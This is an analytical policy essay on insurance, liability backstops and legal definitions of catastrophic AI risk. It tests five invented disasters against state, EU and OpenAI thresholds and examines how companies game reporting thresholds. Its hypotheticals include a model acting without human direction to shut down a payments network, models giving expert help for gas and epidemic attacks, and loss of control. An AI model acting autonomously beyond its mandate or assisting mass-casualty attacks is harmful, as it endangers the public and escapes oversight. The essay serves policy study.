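GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It treats catastrophes from frontier AI separately, including unconventional weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control. For these it suggests purpose-built instruments such as a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders, in this case AI developers), catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

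Those three categories describe kinds of disaster but don't yet specify what would trigger a payout. Afroze's proposed AI mutual is modeled on the clubs through which shipowners have long insured one another. A mutual could use a simple trigger, paying when a court holds a member liable. Its members also understand the technology and could make inspection a condition of joining. However, a mutual of frontier AI companies would have perhaps five large members, so one disaster could empty the fund. Members might also hesitate to let rivals inspect their unreleased models.

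**A federal backstop.** CSIS wants Congress to prepare layers of coverage like those in American nuclear law, but to delay the federal layer until there is better data on losses. Its figures come from an AIUC report whose co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the industry pool covered up to $20 billion, private insurers or developers would pay the first $500 million of a $30 billion loss, the pool would pay the next $20 billion and the government would pay the remaining $9.5 billion.

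CSIS says the trigger needs careful drafting and asks for the statute to include a defined category of model failure, a loss threshold and an official who certifies the event. The threshold is the easiest to check. "Failure" is harder, because a model that helps the station attackers has arguably done what its users asked. If a thousand companies' agents delete records after an update, the developer may blame the customers' instructions. Officials know where every nuclear reactor is, but as CSIS points out, companies have built foundation models into millions of business processes.

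The exclusions could also prevent the backstop from paying out. If its threshold counted only *insured* losses, as the terrorism programme's does, every insurer that excluded AI would reduce the total. An AI disaster could cause $30 billion of damage and not reach a $10 billion threshold because most of the victims had no cover. Congress avoided this problem with terrorism by requiring insurers to offer the coverage, and an AI backstop would probably need the same rule.

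Friedman proposes **shared residual liability**, which would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. If a company owed $50 billion and could pay only $20 billion, its rivals would split the remaining $30 billion, and a rival with a 40% share would owe $12 billion. This would give each developer a reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them.

Friedman's preferred trigger, that the responsible company can no longer pay, is the easiest of the four to verify. Bankruptcy courts routinely establish this, although the process is slow and a company might move assets to an affiliate beforehand. Friedman worries that this trigger could destroy a developer close to an important safety breakthrough, and so considers alternatives such as a fixed sum or an official's decision. A fixed sum is just as easy to check once there is a judgment, but an official's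 decision would be as open to dispute as the certification of terrorism.

The method for setting each company's share is a bigger weakness. Friedman suggests estimating a company's riskiness from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure company size, so a careful large developer would owe more than a reckless small one, and adding safeguards wouldn't reduce a company's share. A formula that included audit results would reward safety better but would be easier to dispute.

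The AI industry's combined assets are also limited. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI-assisted epidemic that did as much damage could bankrupt every developer. Developers as a group would have little financial incentive to prevent losses beyond their combined assets, just as a single company now has little incentive to prevent losses beyond its own.

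## Which disasters fall outside the definitions, and what behaviour do the lines reward?

Applying several definitions to the same disasters is the easiest way to see the gaps between them. The five examples here are invented events in the United States, each involving a frontier model from a large developer that could have foreseen the danger.

- **Gas attack.** A political group gets expert-level help from a model and releases a toxic gas in a shopping centre, killing 30 people and seriously injuring 40. Insured losses are $80 million.
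- **Payments attack.** A model acting without any human direction shuts down a payments network for ten days. Businesses lose $4 billion in sales, but the damage to property, including data, is only $100 million.
- **Cold-store fault.** Small food companies use the same AI agent to run their cold stores. Over two months, a fault in the agent spoils $300,000 of stock at each of 10,000 companies, a total of $3 billion.
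- **Outbreak.** A lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills 20,000 people, and never explains why. The attacker got the instructions from a model, but published papers contained them in much the same form.
- **Market crash.** Trading agents built on one model all sell at once, and shares lose $500 billion in value.

The EU column in the table assumes that the same events happen in Europe. The last two columns show whether an insurance exclusion applies, so a "yes" there means the policyholder loses cover. The Lloyd's clause, LMA 5567A, is in the victims' cyber policies, and the Verisk form, CG 40 47, is in the developer's general liability policy.

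| Event | Catastrophic risk in state law? | Systemic risk in EU law? | Severe harm to OpenAI? | Does the US terrorism programme pay? | Does the Lloyd's clause remove cover? | Does the Verisk form remove cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack | Yes | Probably | No | No, but the Treasury could certify it | No | Yes |
| Payments attack | Probably not | Probably | No | No | No | Little to remove |
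| Cold-store fault | No | Doubtful | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outbreak | No | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Market crash | No | Possibly | Arguably | No | No | Nothing to remove |

The only clear "yes" in the state-law column goes to the gas attack, which is probably the smallest of the five disasters.

### Why the larger disasters don't count

The outbreak kills nearly 300 times as many people as the gas attack harms, but state law excludes it because the information was public. This exclusion makes sense if the attacker could have followed the papers without a model, because the model then made little difference. But if the attacker also asked why a culture kept dying, and the model worked out the reason, that advice was probably not in the papers and the exclusion would not cover it. A developer assessing its model in advance can't know which of these conversations will happen.

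OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no exclusion for public information, so 20,000 deaths easily qualify. The company still may not have put stronger safeguards on the model, because a search engine could already have found these papers in 2021, the company's baseline year. The EU answer is also doubtful, because an older model could have repeated the same papers.

Verisk's exclusion applies to injuries arising from generative AI whether or not the information was public. The developer might therefore have had no duty under the state laws to plan for this outbreak, and no liability insurance to pay the victims' families.

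The cold-store fault falls outside the state definition for two reasons. The losses probably come from 10,000 incidents instead of one, and a malfunction of this kind isn't on the list of qualifying conduct. The losses are also far below OpenAI's threshold, at 1.5% of $200 billion. Yet an insurer that covered thousands of the food companies would worry about this event most.

Whether the payments attack falls within the state-law definition depends on whether lost sales are a loss of property. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to the California State Assembly. Merchants who were owed money under contracts would have had a better argument under that wording, although a shop that only missed a week's customers might still have struggled to make the case. Verisk's form makes little difference here because general liability policies mostly don't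 cover a stranger's lost income anyway.

The Lloyd's column reads "no" throughout because no state directed any of the attacks. If a foreign intelligence service had launched the payments attack, coverage would depend on which clause the victims had accepted. LMA 5567A would exclude their losses if ten days without payments had a major detrimental impact on the country. The broadest model clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), excludes any loss from a state's cyber operation, so it would exclude even a $5,000 loss. The Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2025) also excludes retaliatory operations between specified states, without requiring a major impact.

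In the terrorism programme, the gas attack passes the $5 million minimum for certification, but its $80 million of insured losses would not reach the $200 million yearly trigger on their own. The outbreak probably could not be certified, because nobody can show that the attacker wanted to coerce the public or influence the government. Even with a clear political motive, most of the 20,000 deaths would add little to the losses counted, since the programme covers commercial property and casualty insurance, including workers' compensation, but not life or health insurance. Snape warns in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* that cyberterrorism and exclusions in their own policies could also leave businesses exposed.

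Leaving out market crashes makes sense given the size of the market. US shares are worth well over $50 trillion, so a loss of $500 billion is a fall of less than 1%, which happens on many ordinary days. State law explicitly excludes such losses. OpenAI's definition refers to hundreds of billions of dollars of "economic damage" without specifying whether paper losses count. If they do, an ordinary fall in share prices could meet the definition, so the company probably has something narrower in mind.

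Changing the numbers in the state laws would have little effect on these results. Halving the $1 billion threshold would change nothing in that column. Cutting it to $50 million would bring in the payments attack, because of its $100 million of property damage. The other three events would stay out however low the threshold was. To cover them, a legislator would have to change the list of causes and the exclusions.

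### What a casualty is worth

A definition that accepts either casualties or money implies an exchange rate between them, whether or not the drafters thought about it:

implied value per casualty = money threshold ÷ casualty threshold

| Definition | Casualties | Money | Implied value per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| SB 53 in July 2025, and the RAISE Act as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
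| OpenAI's severe harm, at its lowest | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | 5 | $5 million | $1 million |

OpenAI's wording, "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, is too loose to give a single dollar figure per person. It could mean 9,000 people and $200 billion, which is about $22 million per person, or 2,000 people and $900 billion, which is $450 million per person.

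California's legislators doubled the implied dollar value of a casualty, probably without intending to, when they cut the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 and left the dollar threshold unchanged.

The obvious comparison is with the "value of a statistical life", which US agencies use to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average this would save one life. That is the current official figure, for 2025, in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. (The round figure of $10 million in the earlier epidemic example would have been about right in 2016.)

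By this measure, the state laws value a casualty at 1.4 times the official value of a life, and OpenAI at about seven times. But the comparison is rough. The thresholds treat a serious injury and a death as equal, while the official figure is for deaths. If a serious injury is worth a tenth of a death, the harm to people in the gas attack comes to about $483 million:

(30 × $14.2 million) + (40 × $1.42 million) = $482.8 million

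That is $6.9 million per casualty, so on this assumption state law values these casualties at nearly three times the official rate. The official value also reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves. They might pay more, or less, to prevent a disaster that kills 50 of their neighbours at once.

The bigger problem with treating the thresholds as prices is that nobody can trade one against the other. An attack that harmed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would miss both of California's thresholds, although at $20 million per casualty it comes to $1.7 billion. A legislature could fix this with a combined test:

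casualties ÷ 50 + property damage ÷ $1 billion > 1

The attack would score 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 and qualify. The drawback of this scoring is as much political as practical, because legislators would have to put a price on injured people openly instead of leaving others to do it.

### Ten years of inflation

None of the three state laws adjusts its money threshold for inflation, so $1 billion will be a lower threshold in real terms by 2036. Inflation does not affect the threshold of 50 people.

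| Yearly inflation | Value of $1 billion after ten years, in today's money | Threshold needed to keep its value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820 million | $1.22 billion |
| 3% | $744 million | $1.34 billion |
| 5% | $614 million | $1.63 billion |

At 3% inflation, a cyberattack that would destroy $750 million of property today would just pass California's threshold if it destroyed the same property ten years from now.

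The value of a casualty implied by state law would stay at $20 million, while the official value of a life has been rising with prices and real incomes. That official value rose 48%, from $9.6 million in 2015 to $14.2 million in 2025. If it rose by the same percentage over the next decade, it would reach about $21 million, exceeding the state-law figure.

Inflation is a fairly mild problem for SB 53, because it slowly makes the law stricter and gives developers a bit more to assess. It does more harm when crossing a threshold moves money or takes away rights. Under the FRONTIER Act, inflation would gradually extend the assessors' immunity to smaller disasters, so more victims would lose the right to sue them.

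The terrorism programme's $5 million minimum dates from 2002, and US consumer prices have risen by more than 80% since then. The House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* would double the minimum starting in 2029, which would roughly restore its original value. The Senate's bill keeps the existing structure, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. The regulator was already using the nuclear figures when it considered Three Mile Island in 1980, and prices have roughly quadrupled since then.

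### What people do near a threshold

Suppose that crossing a threshold of 50 casualties costs a company $5 million in audits and reports. Estimating 49 casualties instead of 51 saves all of that money, but reducing the likely toll from 5,000 to 60, or from 45 to zero, saves nothing. A sharp line therefore gives the company a strong reason to argue about small differences near it, and no extra reason to reduce harms far above or far below it. The company might also save money by dividing one large harm into several smaller ones, or by counting the harm later.

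The evidence that people respond this way comes from other industries. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) studies public purchasing in Colombia, where officials estimate a purchase's cost before choosing a procedure. They can use a quick small-purchase procedure below one threshold, and normally have to hold an open tender above a second, much higher one.

If officials ignored the thresholds, the number of purchases should change smoothly as the estimated value rises. Instead, there were 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase threshold than a smooth pattern would predict. These made up 86% of all purchases valued within 5% below that threshold. There were also 3,157 extra purchases just below the tender threshold.

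Round numbers can't explain the cluster, because Colombia's thresholds move every January with the minimum wage and the cluster moved with them. Avoiding a tender also seems to have cost the public money. Purchases that officials kept below the tender threshold attracted 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for those just above it, and got smaller discounts. Colombian law lets officials enlarge a contract after awarding it, and 46.2% of these purchases ended up above the threshold.

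American companies do something similar. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) examined disclosure and governance rules that apply once the shares held by outsiders are worth more than $25 million, $75 million or $700 million. Significantly more companies were just below each threshold than just above it, according to Drexel LeBow's summary of the study. Ewens and colleagues estimated from this behaviour that the rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value.

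Counts of people can also cluster below a legal threshold. In Ontario, employers must give 12 weeks' notice instead of eight when a mass layoff reaches 200 people. Morris estimates that this rule produces about 30% more layoffs just below 200.

None of these studies concerns AI, and the comparison is limited because an employer can choose how many people to dismiss, while a developer can't choose how many people an attack kills. A developer does control its forecast of the harm, whether it counts several failures as one incident, and the size of its training runs. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and stay outside all three state laws. Few would do this now, because complying with the laws costs little compared with a tenth of a frontier training run. Licensed assessors and the threat of suspension would give companies a stronger reason to stay below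 the threshold.

It would also be very hard to catch anybody doing this. The Colombian study used data on more than half a million purchases. Statisticians couldn't find a cluster among frontier developers, because there are only a few of them and state law doesn't require them to forecast a number of victims. A developer can just decide that a risk isn't "material".

### Bad estimates without bad intentions

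Companies can wrongly place accidents below a reporting threshold without intending to. GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), a federal audit, examined five American railroads that had to report accidents above a damage threshold. They had understated the damage by 52% in 171 cases, and should have reported 52 of the 532 accidents they had not reported. The main cause was carelessness, as safety officers used rough estimates from the scene and didn't check them against the repair shops' figures. One railroad that used those figures reported accurately.

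A developer with 72 hours to report an incident will depend on early estimates, especially of the damage to other companies' systems. An auditor could check whether the developer ever corrects those estimates.

Reported figures can cluster even on the side of a threshold that brings more scrutiny. American healthcare organisations must promptly report data breaches that affect 500 or more people. Vanwyk, in *A Note About 500 Breach “Markers”*, found dozens of reports that gave exactly 500 or 501. Most seem to have been placeholders from organisations that knew they had passed the threshold but hadn't finished counting. At the end of 2023, 53 of them had still not updated the number.

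Delay may be less common than the incentives suggest. Buyers of healthcare often judge American hospitals by how many patients die within 30 days of surgery, so a hospital could improve its record by keeping dying patients alive until day 31. *Using a National Representative Sample*, a study of about 1.7 million patients, found no sign of this at any of the 158 hospitals it tested. The finding may not apply as well to companies, because doctors probably have stronger scruples about how they treat a dying patient than a company's lawyers have about which date they give for discovering an incident.

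People also tend to remember one line and forget the rest. Britain once required employers to report major injuries and any injury that kept somebody off work for more than three days. A study summarised by the workplace regulator, HSE, found that employers reported only 30% of the injuries they should have. They mostly reported because of the three-day rule, and tended to miss major injuries when the worker came back within three days.

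### Several thresholds instead of one

One remedy is to replace the single line with a series of smaller steps. If crossing the line costs a company $5 million, a legislature could instead set five lines that cost $1 million each. The company would then gain much less from understating any one estimate, and it would have some reason to reduce harms at every level.

The drawback is that the company would have five lines to argue about. Chile sorts its public tenders into several bands, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found tenders clustered below two of the cutoffs. They found no cluster at another cutoff after Chile abolished it, so removing a line seems to prevent clustering there. The British experience also suggests that companies would follow the most memorable step and neglect the others.

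A less burdensome approach would keep one threshold for reports and add a lower one for records. Britain did this in April 2012, according to HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes*. Employers now need to report an injury only if it is fatal, falls into one of the more serious categories, or keeps somebody off work for more than seven days, but they must still keep a record if the absence is more than three days. The regulator receives fewer reports and can ask for the records later. However, the change made the statistics harder to compare across years.

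An AI law could require developers to record harms affecting, say, five or more people, and to report harms affecting more than 50. This would help an investigator who already suspected something. It would not help with the outbreak or the market crash, which state law excludes regardless of size.

### Adding up small losses

Adding smaller harms together would make it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting up a large one. American law already does this for layoffs. An employer must give notice of certain mass layoffs of 50 or more people, and PolicyRisk explains that smaller rounds at one site within 90 days count together. An employer that dismisses 49 people every few weeks must therefore give notice, unless it can show that the rounds had separate causes. The Cleveland Fed's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and WARN Act* (2024) notes that employers may still structure layoffs to avoid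 the law.

A good argument for counting this way is that repeated small failures can reveal more than a single large one. The National Law Review makes this point about health data. A hospital with five breaches in a year, each affecting 200 patients, probably has worse security than one with a single breach affecting 1,000.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 wasn't limited to single incidents, so a developer might have had to add together a series of thefts by one model. The draft still wouldn't have covered the cold-store fault, because malfunctions weren't among the conduct it listed. To cover that event, legislators would have to let losses be added together and also widen the list of causes.

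The main danger of cumulative counting is that it has no natural limit. If a model has 500 million users and its mistakes cost each of them $2 a year, the annual total is $1 billion. Almost any popular product would count as catastrophic by that standard. The law would need a time limit, a common cause and probably a minimum loss per victim, as one of the nuclear tests has. With a 90-day limit and a $10,000 minimum, the cold-store losses would count together, but two million frauds of $1,000 each would not, and some people would object to that exclusion too.

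Developers would also have to find out what their customers had lost, and many customers would rather not tell them. Totals are easy to get wrong when several organisations report the same failure. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026), a study of Britain's mandatory cybersecurity reporting, describes a breach at one supplier that affected several Scottish health boards. In principle, different authorities could each have received a report of the same breach.

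### Adjusting for prices

Indexing is the simplest remedy, because a regulator only has to update a number. The US Federal Railroad Administration has adjusted its damage threshold for reporting accidents for decades, so that accident counts from different years include the same minimum amount of damage. The threshold rose from $6,700 in 1989 to $10,700 in 2017, when the agency added $200.

Adjusting damage thresholds for inflation has small drawbacks. The Federal Railroad Administration's formula used wage data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing in 2001, so the agency had to find another source and write a new formula. For an AI law, lawmakers would have to choose an index for a mixture of buildings, databases and stolen cryptocurrency, whose prices don't move together. If California adjusted its threshold and New York did not, developers would also lose some of the convenience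 of a shared definition.

Raising a threshold can also reduce the number of reports. In April 2026 the US pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed changing its definition of a reportable accident, and it had to address the objection that fewer reports would make its database less useful and weaken oversight. Indexing keeps a law's coverage constant in real terms, but a regulator that has come to rely on the extra reports a fixed threshold brings in as prices rise may not want that.

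Indexing also does nothing to prevent clustering. In Colombia, officials found the new threshold every January, and the clustering continued. Indexing would not change any result in the table either. It is worth including in any new law because it is easy to add, but it is not worth much political effort.

### Counting near misses

A near-miss rule doesn't depend on casualties, so a company can't avoid it by disputing how many there were. As noted earlier, a broad rule could still overwhelm officials with trivial reports and burden the developers that monitor their systems most closely. Another objection, based on experience elsewhere, is that many people don't report even when they are supposed to.

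Aviation has some of the best safety reporting of any industry, yet *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes the reporting of events less serious than accidents as voluntary or weakly enforced. It cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said fear of blame, stigma and career damage suppressed reports. It also cites a study of American airlines in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. This is discouraging because the reporting system is meant to give warning before an accident, although a crash may also teach people what to look for.

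Compulsory reporting also has gaps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* estimates that about two-thirds of these may be missing from the mandatory reports. This estimate is rough because the incident and report counts cover different periods, and the study couldn't establish why so many were missing.

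*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a simple model to show why such gaps matter. The extra pressure on a company depends on the penalty it faces multiplied by the chance that a report reaches the regulator in a usable form:

expected exposure per incident = penalty × chance that a usable report arrives

If the penalty is $1 million and the regulator has a one in three chance of hearing about an incident, a developer's expected penalty is about $333,000 per incident. Doubling either the penalty or the share of incidents the regulator hears about would raise that to about $667,000. A near-miss rule could therefore achieve as much by protecting employees who report and requiring a minimum level of monitoring as by setting much larger fines.

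Of the five events, a near-miss rule would be most likely to prevent the payments attack, because a model that can shut down a payments network may well have escaped from something smaller first. The cold-store agent might also have spoiled a few deliveries before the fault spread. Before the outbreak, there may have been nothing to report except a conversation about published papers.
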